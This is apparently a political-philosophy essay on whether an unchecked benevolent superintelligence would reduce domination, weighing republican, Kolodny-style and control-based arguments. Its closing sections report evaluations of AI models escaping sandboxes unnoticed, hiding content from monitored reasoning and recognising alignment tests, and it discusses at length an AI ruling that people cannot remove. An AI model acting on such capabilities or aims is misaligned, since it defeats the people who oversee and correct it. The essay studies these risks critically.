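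Suppose the village starts under a despotic state that can already interfere in all thousand choices, and the superintelligence replaces it. The number of dominated choices stays at 1,000, because the state already had power over the 150 that husbands and employers controlled. If we count each choice once for every master who can interfere in it, the total falls from 1,150 to 1,000. Expected interference falls if the superintelligence's yearly chance of interfering in each choice is less than three percentage points above the state's.

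| What we count | Before, under a well-controlled government | Before, under a despotic state | Under the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated choices | 150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected interference per year | 30 | 30, plus the state's own | 1,000 × its chance per choice |
| Masters, counted in each choice | 150 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

If the despotic state survived and the superintelligence did nothing to restrain its officials, the villagers would have two masters in every choice, and the count of masters would rise to 2,000. The superintelligence therefore has to replace or restrain the state to reduce domination by this measure.

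Christopher McMahon complained in 2005 that republican theory is indeterminate on some crucial policy issues. Pettit rejected this in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (2006), but McMahon's complaint seems fair in this case until republicans say which total of domination they mean.

If the 20 per cent figure for expected interference counted only past interference, it would have the same gap as the official counts of violence. On Carter and Kramer's view, the 30 cases should include interference that people avoid by keeping quiet, so the true starting figure may be well above what a survey would find.

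The figure also leaves out the freedom that abusers lose. On the pure negative view, preventing someone from doing something always makes them unfree to do it, so a violent husband whom the superintelligence restrains is no longer free to hit his wife. The example ignores this loss because hitting people isn't a basic liberty. Even if we counted it, ending the violence would probably increase overall freedom, since a woman who needn't fear her husband can combine her actions in many more ways.

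A more serious difficulty is that an average doesn't show how interference is distributed. The village's thirty cases come from many separate people, so a bad year in one household needn't mean a bad year in another. The superintelligence has a single will, so its interference could come all at once. A 3 per cent chance per choice might mean thirty scattered cases every year, or a 3 per cent chance each year that it interferes with everyone in every choice. In the second case, the chance of at least one such catastrophe over ten years would be about 26 per cent. The expected number of cases is the same, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two.

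### One master or several

Replacing the despotic state makes the villagers freer if a choice is less free with two masters than with one. If it isn't, ending the power that husbands and employers held under the state does not reduce the villagers' domination.

Suppose two brothers inherit a slave, and each can whip or sell him without asking the other. One brother then gives up his share, so the slave has one master instead of two. Few people would say he is now any freer. Lovett and Pettit's definition seems to fit this reaction, since it requires that *no* agent have uncontrolled power to interfere, and the remaining brother still has that power.

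Ruth's case suggests the opposite. Colin can sack her for speaking at the town meeting. Suppose her husband can also beat her for it. If her husband loses that power, she seems freer to speak, even though Colin can still sack her.

This might be only because a beating is worse than losing a job. To set severity aside, suppose that Colin and his foreman can each sack Ruth, and that Colin takes this power away from the foreman. Ruth can't lose the same job twice, so the worst that can happen to her stays the same. But she used to need two men's permission to speak, and now she needs only one's. If having to live by permission is what is wrong with domination, needing permission from more people should be worse. So the brothers' slave has gained something too, though it is easy to overlook when he is still a slave.

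Having a second master can also make it impossible to avoid punishment. If Colin will sack Ruth for opposing his plan to pump waste into the bay, and her landlord will evict her unless she opposes it, she will lose either her job or her home.

But counting every master in full gives a result that republicans can hardly accept. Imagine that the village has no laws, and that each of its hundred people can interfere with everyone weaker. The strongest villager has no masters and the weakest has ninety-nine. The total is 4,950, or 49,500 if each person has ten choices. A superintelligence that disarmed them all and took absolute power would cut the total by 98 per cent, to 1,000. Thomas Hobbes likewise argued that people should submit to an absolute sovereign to escape the dangers of living without one. Republicans can agree that lawlessness is terrible, but this measure treats giving all power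 to one ruler as almost the complete abolition of domination.

Counting only dominated choices doesn't work well here either. The lawless village has 990, because everyone except the strongest person has a master in all ten choices. Under the superintelligence there are 1,000. By this measure, the lawless village is slightly freer, and the weakest villager gains nothing by exchanging ninety-nine masters for one.

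It seems most plausible that an extra master makes a choice less free, but by less than the first does. The first already takes away the person's independence, while each extra one adds another person to please. Suppose that each extra master counts half as much as the first. Under the well-controlled government, the thirty villagers would need at least thirteen private dominators per choice before the superintelligence reduced total domination. Replacing the despotic state would lower the total only modestly, from 1,075 to 1,000, or by about 7 per cent. It would be an improvement as long as extra masters counted for anything at all.

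Any such sum also leaves out how each master's power depends on the others'. If the two brothers could whip their slave only when both agreed, each could protect him from the other. The pair would still dominate him, but less than a single owner would. Republicans divide the powers of government for a similar reason. A despotic state with quarrelling generals might therefore dominate people less than a superintelligence that needed nobody's agreement, even though the state contained more potential masters.

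### Severity and the worst off

So far, Colin's power to sack Ruth has counted the same as a power to kill her. We can include Pettit's idea of intensity by scoring each power from 0 to 10, according to how badly and how easily its holder could interfere. Suppose the private dominators score 4 on average, the despotic state scores 8, and the superintelligence scores 10. In the case with the well-controlled government, weighted domination then rises from 600 to 10,000.

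Under the despotic state, the superintelligence no longer comes out ahead on the count of masters. The state contributes 8,000 and the private dominators 600, so replacing them raises the total from 8,600 to 10,000. The state would have to score above 9.4 for the replacement to lower the total. Some totalitarian states might come close, since they can kill or imprison almost anyone, but they need informers and soldiers to do it. The superintelligence would be worse on this measure largely because it could use its power so easily.

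Giving more weight to severe interference can also strengthen the case for the superintelligence. Carter and Steiner prefer to measure freedom without judging which actions matter more. But the philosopher Charles Taylor objected that freedom to express one's religion can't count the same as freedom to cross the road whatever the traffic lights show. Boccacci says Kramer answered this objection by adding "evaluative multipliers", which give some freedoms more weight.

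We could weight acts of interference in the same way. Suppose a typical case of private abuse counts as 6, while the superintelligence's interference is always well meant and mild, as when it stops Joan from buying a boat, and counts as 1. The thirty private cases then total 180, and the superintelligence would still do better with up to an 18 per cent yearly chance of interfering in each choice. If its interference were terrible and counted as 10, the limit would be 1.8 per cent. Severity therefore counts heavily against the superintelligence if we measure what it *could* do, and in its favour if we measure what it probably *would* do.

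Lovett's rule counts everyone's domination equally, but many people think the worst off should have priority. In the well-governed village, the worst off are the thirty, with five dominated choices each. Under the superintelligence they have ten each, so by this measure even the people it rescues become worse off. A slave who already had no protection in any of her ten choices would be neither better nor worse off.

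Priority for the worst off favours the superintelligence if we measure interference instead. Each of the thirty faces a 20 per cent chance of interference in each of five choices, and so can expect one case a year. They would do better under the superintelligence as long as its chance of interfering in each choice was below 10 per cent, whereas the limit for the village as a whole was 3 per cent. Priority also favours the superintelligence if we count masters. Someone with three private dominators in each of five choices goes from fifteen masters to ten, so three per choice is enough for the superintelligence to reduce the count, whereas the village total required seven.

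The people with most to gain are therefore those with several masters, or one who often interferes. A trafficked woman may have to satisfy a recruiter, a pimp and a moneylender. Her neighbour, whose easygoing employer has never punished anyone, has little to gain on any of these measures. It seems reasonable to give the trafficked woman's gain extra weight, but whether it outweighs the neighbour's loss also depends on how bad it is to have a ruler who leaves people alone.

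### Counting both power and interference

A republican can value non-interference as well as non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, but always under known rules that nobody can apply arbitrarily. Its members are free from arbitrary power but can choose hardly anything for themselves. Most people would hate to live there, which suggests that non-interference has some value of its own. Skinner gives non-interference and non-domination roughly equal value, while Pettit thinks non-domination matters more.

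Boccacci also combines the two, but he starts from the liberal side. He discusses a slave whose master asks little of her and gives her plenty of resources. If she left, she would be destitute and other people would constantly interfere with her. She has more negative freedom as a slave, and Boccacci thinks liberals have to admit this. But he argues that domination lowers the quality of her freedom. People under a benevolent superintelligence might similarly have more freedom than before, but of lower quality.

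Anyone who counts both power and interference needs to decide how many dominated choices are as bad as one act of interference. If the superintelligence never interfered with anyone's basic liberties, it would prevent 30 cases of interference a year in the well-governed village and add 850 dominated choices, or about 28 for each case prevented. Since everyone has ten basic liberties, this is like putting nearly three people under its power for a year to spare one person one act of interference. Many of us would accept that to prevent a rape or a savage beating. It seems much less acceptable if it only saves someone from losing a day's pay for speaking at a meeting. If the superintelligence itself interfered in ten cases a year, it would reduce interference by only 20 cases overall, and the equivalent of more than four people would be under its power for each.

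Accepting the bargain doesn't necessarily make people freer. Someone who equates freedom with non-domination should say that the villagers have lost freedom and gained safety, and that the exchange may have been worth it. Carter and Kramer can say that the villagers have become freer, because violence and the threat of it had stopped them from doing so much. Republicans and their critics could therefore agree about whether to build the superintelligence but disagree about whether it made people freer.

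Under the despotic state, a ruler already has power over all thousand of the villagers' choices, so a kinder ruler interferes less without adding any dominated choices. But the villagers do lose the hope of outliving the despot or overthrowing him.

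## The view that only people can be our superiors

On all of these measures, a machine's power over people is the same sort of thing as a husband's or a despot's. Niko Kolodny thinks we mind slavery and despotism because they rank us below another person. In *The Pecking Order* (2024), a summary of his 2023 book of the same name, he calls the value at stake "noninferiority". If he is right, it matters a great deal whether the most powerful agent in the world is a person.

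### Ranking below someone

Wilson's (2024) review, also titled *The Pecking Order*, describes how Kolodny sorts many of our claims on one another into two kinds. With claims to improvement, we ask others to make our lives better, for example by keeping us safe. With claims against invasion, we ask them to keep off our bodies and perhaps our property. Kolodny imagines an ideal state that meets every claim to improvement and uses force only in justified defence. Most of us would still think such a state had to justify ruling us. Neither kind of claim explains why, so Kolodny adds a claim against inferiority. The state puts some people above the rest of us because it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people" (quoted in Sharp 2023, *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*).

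One person can rank below another by being under the other's power or authority, as a slave is. But someone can also be inferior by having less power over third parties, or by getting less respect, courtesy and help for no good reason. Caste makes people inferior in these ways, even if they have no master. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, discusses Gädeke's example of a taxi driver who drives past a black person to pick up a white person standing behind them. The driver does not interfere with anyone's choice, but white people still have more power than black people to get a taxi.

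Subordination also requires at least one party to respond to the inequality. The stronger party may use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker party may submit by feeling afraid, or grateful that the power goes unused. If easygoing Colin never takes advantage of his power to sack Ruth, and she is neither frightened nor grateful, he dominates her without subordinating her.

Kolodny objects only to "untempered" inequalities of this kind. Tempering factors make an inequality less objectionable or not objectionable at all. One such factor is a limit on authority. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) gives the examples of flight attendants, who can give passengers orders only on the plane, and teachers, who can tell students to do only certain things. An inequality is also less objectionable if it is brief or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals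 in some other relationship, as a boss and a worker might be as citizens.

None of this does much to temper the power of a state, which is permanent, extensive and almost impossible to escape. Kolodny therefore adds conditions for the people who run it. They should have no more discretion than their job requires, for instance, and citizens should have equal influence over what they do.

### Why a machine would not be a superior

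On Kolodny's theory, only individual, natural persons can be superiors or inferiors. He thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. For example, a clerk may rank below the head of the tax office, but it is odd to say she ranks below the office itself. He says the same of artificial persons, though that term usually means entities such as corporations, so he may not have had thinking machines in mind.

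Read literally, though, the restriction implies that nobody can rank below a superintelligence if it is not a natural person. Ending the power of husbands, employers and traffickers would then remove a great deal of subordination and add none. In the village of a hundred, up to thirty people had a superior before, and afterwards nobody would. This is an inference from Kolodny's theory that he does not draw himself.

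In an odd way, the superintelligence would even pass his test of equal influence, which requires that everyone subject to a power have as much opportunity as any other individual to influence how it is used. A human dictatorship fails this test because the dictator has all the influence, whereas people under the superintelligence would be equal because none of them would have any.

People might also be freer by Kolodny's standards. He describes freedom as having no master, being insulated from invasion, and having the resources for a fulfilling life. A benevolent superintelligence could provide the resources and get rid of human masters. It is more doubtful that people would be insulated from invasion, since the superintelligence could invade anyone's body or property even if it never did.

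The gain would be incomplete. The superintelligence stops abuse, exploitation and coercion, but the taxi driver is guilty of none of these. Colin's friends could still look down on people who pack fish. And if some people controlled the superintelligence, everyone else would rank below them. That danger might shrink over time, since according to *Automatic Authorities* (2024), growing reliance on AI is likely to concentrate power in the systems more than in the people who deploy them.

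### Whether the exclusion covers an agent with a will

Kolodny loses little by denying that collective bodies can be our superiors, because anyone with a complaint against the state can redirect it to officials. For example, a clerk who cannot rank below the tax office can still object to ranking below its head. With a superintelligence that nobody controls, there is no official to complain about, so the complaint disappears. Counting only people as superiors would therefore decide the whole case for a superintelligence, though it hardly matters for states.

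The view is also less plausible for a superintelligence than for a tax office. A tax office has no place in a ranking of individuals, but a superintelligence might be a single agent that talks to Ruth every day and gives her orders. If a despot arrived from another planet, sat on a throne and made everybody kneel, his subjects would surely rank below him, although he isn't human. If they discovered a century later that he was made in a factory, it would be hard to believe that they had never been his inferiors. And if they were his inferiors all along, then being artificial doesn't prevent an agent from being a superior.

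Kolodny could answer that rank exists only within a group. He traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, and the hens' pecking order doesn't include the farmer. A superintelligence as separate from human society as the farmer is from the flock might likewise be nobody's superior. But the farmer still decides which hens to kill, so his power can harm them even though he is outside their pecking order.

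Which comparison is better depends on why inferiority is bad, and Sharp complains that Kolodny doesn't say. Kolodny bases claims to improvement on our interest in a flourishing life, but names no interest behind claims against inferiority. Perhaps inferiority is bad because people who are moral equals should not live as if they weren't. In that case, it may matter that the superintelligence was never our equal. Or perhaps it is bad because inferiors spend their lives placating someone, which people could do with a machine as easily as with a king.

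The inference is therefore more reliable for a superintelligence that works unseen than for one that behaves like a monarch. Even a modest superintelligence would use its power whenever it stopped an abuser, and many of the people it protected would be grateful, so the inequality would register in the way Kolodny requires. If it did count as a superior, the usual tempering factors would not help, because its power would be permanent, unlimited and impossible to escape. Everybody would then have an untempered superior, so there would no longer be a clear gain.

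### What remains of the complaint about alien power

If Kolodny's restriction holds, the superintelligence is nobody's superior. He accepts, however, that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable in itself, though less clearly so than subordination. He doubts that this can be cured. The power would stop being alien only if its commands were somehow commands you gave yourself, and he thinks that is hopeless even for a democratic state.

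Kolodny calls republicans' concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, one about invasion and the other about hierarchy. A benevolent superintelligence tests this claim. If it would never attack anyone and nobody ranks below it, neither concern applies, and republicans should have little left to object to.

But Joan still seems to have a complaint when the superintelligence stops her from buying a boat. It hasn't touched her body or taken anything she owns, and no neighbour has more say than she does. Even if the ban is wise, she can object that the decision was hers to make. Kolodny uses inferiority to explain what is wrong with illiberal state interventions, so on his view an objection like Joan's should lose most of its force if no person imposed the ban. It would probably lose some, since being bossed about by a neighbour is humiliating in a way that being stopped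 by a machine may not be, but it seems unlikely to lose all of it.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions, don't apply when the ruler is an AI. Donahue thinks a different objection remains, which is that AI rule would deny a people the opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. If a superintelligence abolished slavery, for example, the slaves would be rid of their owners, but humanity could take no credit for it. This is a reason to regret the superintelligence's rule, but it concerns neither rank nor freedom, and a trafficked woman might reasonably think it a minor one.

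### Pettit's reply

Pettit answered Kolodny in the seminar draft he presented at New York University in September 2026. One of his examples is Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. Suppose he has nothing but goodwill towards her, and even regrets that the law gives him this power. Pettit says this would solve Nora's problem if her problem were subordination, because Torvald would neither use his power nor endorse it. But he would still dominate her, since she could do as she liked only because he let her. Somebody would have to change the law to end that domination.

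Pettit slightly overstates the contrast. On Kolodny's account, the weaker party's submission can also produce subordination. If Nora felt grateful to Torvald for not using his power, she would still be his inferior, however much he regretted having it. Ending her subordination would therefore take indifference or defiance from her as well as goodwill from him. Pettit himself draws the awkward consequence that people who submit to the powerful are partly to blame for their own subordination, which is harsh on a wife who submits out of fear. But he is still right that, on Kolodny's account, changes in how Nora and Torvald feel and behave could end her subordination without changing Torvald's legal power.

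The superintelligence has roughly the same relation to everyone as the well-meaning Torvald has to Nora, except that it uses its power. Pettit agrees with Kolodny that nobody can rank below a collective body, but he sees this as a difference between the two ideals, not a problem for his own. He could likewise grant that a superintelligence subordinated nobody and object to it just as strongly, because domination requires only an agent with unchecked power to interfere.

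Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about what "domination" means. Kolodny claims that "domination", "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person. Pettit replies that a *dominus* was someone with power over others, and that a slave's main complaint would surely be about that power, not about the low rank that comes with it. Historical examples can't easily settle this, since slaves had both complaints. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that each is wrong for several reasons, any of which would be enough.

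A superintelligence might separate the two complaints, since it could have a master's power without a master's rank. People who would still object to it, even if convinced that it was kind and didn't act superior to anyone, have a reason to side with Pettit, while those who would stop objecting have a reason to side with Kolodny. This test is imperfect because it is hard to imagine being fully convinced that such a powerful agent is kind, and some of the unease may just be ordinary fear. But Joan's complaint doesn't depend on fear, so Pettit has the stronger argument about this case, even if Kolodny is right about caste.

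### Equal subjection

Republicans care about equality too. Cicero wrote that liberty isn't liberty unless it is equal throughout, and Pettit quotes him to support his view that free citizens have an "adequate, equal" degree of security in their basic liberties. Colin and Ruth would be equally at the mercy of the superintelligence, as would presidents and prisoners. A republican might wonder whether this equality makes its power less bad.

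Being equal under the superintelligence doesn't make anyone free. Cicero treats equality as necessary but not sufficient for liberty. Prisoners serving identical sentences in identical cells are equal but not free. Pettit asks for security that is adequate as well as equal, and nobody would have adequate security against the superintelligence. *Automatic Authorities* ties social equality to an equal opportunity to shape the shared terms of social life. Under the superintelligence, nobody could shape those terms unless it allowed them to.

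Equality among subjects also differs from equality between subjects and their ruler. MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that if domination could occur between parties with equal power, it would make no sense to say that domination denies people equal status or stops them from looking others in the eye. On this view, the comparison that matters is between the dominator's power and that of the people it dominates. Making Ruth equal to Colin does not reduce the gap between Ruth and the superintelligence.

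Still, equal subjection would have some value. Human despots have relatives, favourites and informers, and a man whose brother-in-law runs the secret police has power over his neighbours. If nobody could influence the ruler, nobody could have that sort of power. This would be a gain in freedom, but it comes from reducing private domination, so a republican who has already counted it under P shouldn't count it again as a benefit of equality.

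Equality would also spare people the insult of being singled out. At present, Ruth's neighbours say what they like at the town meeting, while she needs Colin's permission. If everybody needed the superintelligence's permission, she would no longer have that grievance. Kolodny's theory explains why this matters, and republicans can accept that sparing people this insult is a good distinct from freedom.

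This equality can't matter very much, though. Suppose that the superintelligence had power over only half of humanity, chosen by lot, and that the other half had no master. A republican should oppose extending its power to everyone, even though doing so would make people more equal, because it would free nobody in the first half and give everybody in the second half a master.

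## Unchecked rule compared with other ways to curb private power

Someone who promotes non-domination has to compare the superintelligence with the present and with every other feasible way of dealing with violent husbands, domineering employers and traffickers. In the village of a hundred, the superintelligence reduced expected interference if its yearly chance of interfering in each choice was below 3 per cent. If better courts and refuges would have halved private abuse without it, the limit falls to 1.5 per cent.

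### Four options

The least ambitious option is to keep the states we have. They protect some people well and others hardly at all, and their own power ranges from fairly well controlled to despotic. Meanwhile, *Digital Domination* argues that AI in the hands of companies already adds to private domination. Social media algorithms can promote or bury any post, and the executives who direct them answer to almost none of the people affected. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. That may have been sensible, but it meant that a private firm was deciding who could stand in an election. People can close their accounts, but the paper argues that avoiding these companies altogether would mean giving up most of the internet. Even then, they would live under politicians whom social media had helped to elect by influencing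 other voters.

Some of the paper's examples are weaker than others. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. He does change his behaviour to avoid a power he can't control, but a spoiled surprise has little to do with the basic liberties. The political examples are stronger, and suggest that private domination will grow if states do nothing, so today's states may be a worse option than they seem.

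Accountable states could instead put AI to work for the weaker party. *Digital Domination* quotes three remedies for domination from an early paper by Pettit: protect the powerless against the resources of the powerful, regulate how the powerful use those resources, or give the powerless new resources of their own. AI might help with all three. It could tell Ruth whether the clause letting Colin call in her loan at will is valid, file her claim if he sacks her, and look for work in another town. For a woman with a violent husband, it could find a place in a refuge and prepare the application for a protection order, without anybody having to watch her home.

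*Digital Domination* discusses work by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automated government could reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and make decisions that don't depend on mood or hunger. The first reason seems weak, since a program without a will can carry out somebody else's. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, and say that automation would reduce domination only if citizens had equal influence over the people who run the system and could challenge its decisions.

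The danger is that AI would also strengthen the state, which would need less cooperation from soldiers and clerks if it automated their jobs. Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit's theory might even allow such a state to do without elections. Suppose officials could use search queries and social media posts to work out what everyone wanted, and gave each person's wishes equal weight. The state would meet Pettit's conditions for popular control as long as people stayed ready to resist a government that ignored those wishes. But then only that readiness would make the government listen, and automation would make resistance less effective.

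An AI guard that only prevented private abuse, and that people could switch off if it went wrong, could do things that courts can't, such as stop a man from hitting his wife in their kitchen. But if a minister could withdraw its protection from a single family, he would have power over everyone who relied on it. A switch that could only turn the guard off for everybody at once would be safer, because a majority that wanted to expose an unpopular minority would have to expose itself too. Even so, a majority that needed little protection might not mind, and people might hesitate to use the switch when they should, because turning off the guard would also help every trafficker.

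| Option | Domination it removes | Domination it leaves or adds | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's states | Some, where law and police work | Much private domination, growing company power, the state's own power | Yes, in democracies |
| Accountable states using AI | Much legal and economic domination | Some violence at home, a stronger state | Yes, while people can still resist |
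| Removable guard | Most private abuse, including violence | The power of whoever holds the switch, and some of the guard's own | Yes, if the switch works |
| Unchecked superintelligence | Nearly all private domination, perhaps state domination too | Power over every choice of every person | No |

If people can build an AI guard that they can switch off, an unchecked superintelligence would prevent only somewhat more abuse, and it would rule permanently. But a guard must be very intelligent to catch every clever abuser, and the more intelligent it is, the harder it is to make sure people can still switch it off. There may be no level of intelligence that is high enough for the job and low enough for people to stay in control. In that case, the choice is between an unchecked ruler and states that tolerate some abuse.

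### Authorities above states, and norms without enforcers

States can't do all of this alone, because many of the companies operate across borders. *Digital Domination* therefore calls for supranational institutions like the European Union. Republicans disagree about how much power such institutions should have. *Resisting the Global Leviathan* (Linger, 2017) traces how Pettit's view changed. In 2010 he proposed global rules, with weaker states forming blocs to balance stronger ones. In 2014 he preferred a series of multilateral agreements that would protect each state's freedom to run its own affairs.

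Linger objects that states would have to uphold these agreements, and so could break them. Pettit himself holds that someone's goodwill towards you does not give you control over them, and Linger thinks this applies equally to a powerful state that promises to behave. He adds that some domination bypasses people's governments. For example, a country that closed its borders to everyone with blue eyes would control people all over the world without coercing any particular government.

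James Bohman would deal with this by spreading power across many linked communities whose citizens could start debates and change the rules. Linger thinks this would not ensure that each community could protect its own members. He wants an overarching authority that can discipline states and companies, and that the people it governs can influence democratically. The case for a superintelligence is similar, since both arguments rely on the claim that somebody above the powerful must take away their option to interfere. But a republican who accepts a world authority because promises aren't enough can hardly accept a superintelligence whose only safeguard is its good intentions.

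Other philosophers doubt that freedom requires an enforcer. Pettit argues that even morally perfect people would need a state, because without one the weak would depend on the goodwill of the strong. Guillery, in *Domination and enforcement*, replies that a state can't remove this dependence, because it can control every powerful person and group in its territory except itself. A citizen can resist the state only if many others are willing to help, and people in a good stateless society could join together against a bully in the same way. They could also agree on rules that kept anyone from gaining enough wealth or office to dominate others, and follow those rules without being forced to.

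Guillery doesn't recommend abolishing real states, whose citizens are not morally perfect. But shared norms can reduce domination among ordinary people too. If nobody in Ruth's town would buy fish from an owner who sacked people for their opinions, Colin would have less power over her without any official gaining more. Simpson thinks norms can play only a supporting role. Disapproval prevents only some theft and even less murder, so other people must be willing to impose heavier penalties, and the victim then depends on their will. "Perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection," he adds. A lock or an alarm might count, but a superintelligence that chose to protect people would not.

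### Whether people are free without a superintelligence

How much freedom the superintelligence would take away depends on how much people already have. Simpson argues that nobody has any freedom by Pettit's standards.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could change his mind. Simpson argues that even if all three masters were kind, they would still dominate the slave, because it would still make sense for him to keep them happy and only their goodwill would restrain them. He compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of a caste once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. If his neighbours have all rejected the caste system, the Dalit may never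 think of danger. But they could change their minds and attack him, and Pettit doesn't count good intentions as protection.

We all live among people who could gang up on us. The state protects us from them, and Pettit relies on the people to control the state, by rebelling as a last resort. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, so the people must hold this power jointly, even before they organise to use it. Simpson thinks this leaves Pettit with a dilemma. If unorganised people don't have joint powers, they can't control the state, so it dominates everyone. If they do, they can also attack any individual, so they dominate everyone themselves.

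Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might form a team don't yet have a team's abilities. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Even if two of them want to attack her, they can't act together unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Asking a neighbour to join in an assault is risky in a decent society, so they will probably never find out that they agree. Until they do, they don't dominate her, though they might one day.

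Citizens who need to resist a government are in a better position, because they may remember earlier protests, belong to civic groups that can organise new ones, and know that others will support them. Lovett and Pettit think the norms that make such resistance possible would also make it hard to recruit people to persecute a random individual. Pettit's later account of the people as a plan-taking team develops the same idea.

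Guillery doubts that a people's power is so easy to confine. Citizens resist a government because of their own view of what a good republic requires, and no higher institution can correct them if that view is mistaken. If most of them came to see a minority as a threat to the republic, they could turn the groups and habits they use to resist the government against that minority. This is a serious worry about actual democracies, especially divided ones. But it doesn't establish Simpson's claim that republican freedom is impossible, because a people might have no shared plan to persecute anyone, and the jogger's neighbours usually have none.

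If Simpson is right, though, the case for the superintelligence becomes much stronger. The villagers would have no non-domination to lose, because their neighbours would already have power over all thousand of their choices, as the despotic state did. The superintelligence would end the neighbours' power by stopping anyone from ganging up. Republicans could answer that a crowd dominates less intensely than a superintelligence, because crowds are hard to assemble and sometimes lose. Simpson thinks joint attacks are easier than people in stable, prosperous countries tend to assume, but surely nothing would be as hard for a superintelligence as a joint attack is for a crowd.

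Simpson's own view would help the case for the superintelligence even more. He concludes that freedom can't require external checks on everyone, and that we have to rely on one another's civic virtue, an inner resistance to the temptation to interfere. People with enough of this resistance don't threaten our freedom. If the same is true of a superintelligence, its benevolence could bring A close to zero. P would also fall, because virtuous husbands and employers would no longer count as dominating anyone, but the superintelligence would still have plenty of violent and greedy people to restrain. Simpson is writing about citizens, none of whom could overpower all the others, so he gives no reason to trust a single agent with unlimited power. Anyone who extends his view to a superintelligence needs to know whether its virtue is real.

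### The chance that it is not benevolent

On Lovett and Pettit's standard of expected non-domination, the superintelligence adds the same domination whether it is kind or cruel. The domination it removes is less certain, because a hostile or indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to protect wives from husbands. Let p be the chance that it is benevolent and stays that way, and suppose that otherwise it protects nobody. People then gain non-domination overall only if

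p × (P + S) > A.

If P + S is 20 per cent larger than A, p has to be above 83 per cent. Anyone who counts expected interference also has to include the harm a hostile superintelligence might do, which could be far worse than all the private abuse it was meant to prevent.

The risk also grows with time. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the superintelligence stops being benevolent, the chance that it is still benevolent after a century is only about 37 per cent, and people can't remove it if it isn't. A removable guard with the same yearly risk would probably fail within the century too, but people could switch it off and rely on courts and police until they had a better one. For the guard, how quickly people notice a failure may matter more than how often it fails.

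Starting with a removable guard would also let people hand power to an unchecked superintelligence later, even after fifty years, whereas they could never take that power back. While they waited, trafficked and battered people would suffer any abuse that the superintelligence would have prevented and the guard did not. That additional abuse may be small if the guard works well, but it would be much larger if the alternative were today's states.

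### Evidence about trustworthiness

Before giving an AI unchecked power, people would need to know whether it was benevolent. If they kept the ability to remove it, they would still need to notice if it went wrong. Researchers can't yet do either reliably, even with AI systems much less powerful than a superintelligence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they judged its evidence and didn't test the models.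 Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. This is poor support for trusting a superintelligence, whose capabilities would not be limited. Anthropic itself acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.

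The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied whether people could catch an AI that misbehaved. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

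One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors can read it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

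AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The newest model AISI tested succeeded in 32 per cent of its attempts. Because the researchers asked the models to escape, the test measured their ability to escape, not their inclination.

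Inclination is harder to measure because models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, that is weak evidence of how it would behave as a ruler whom nobody could test.

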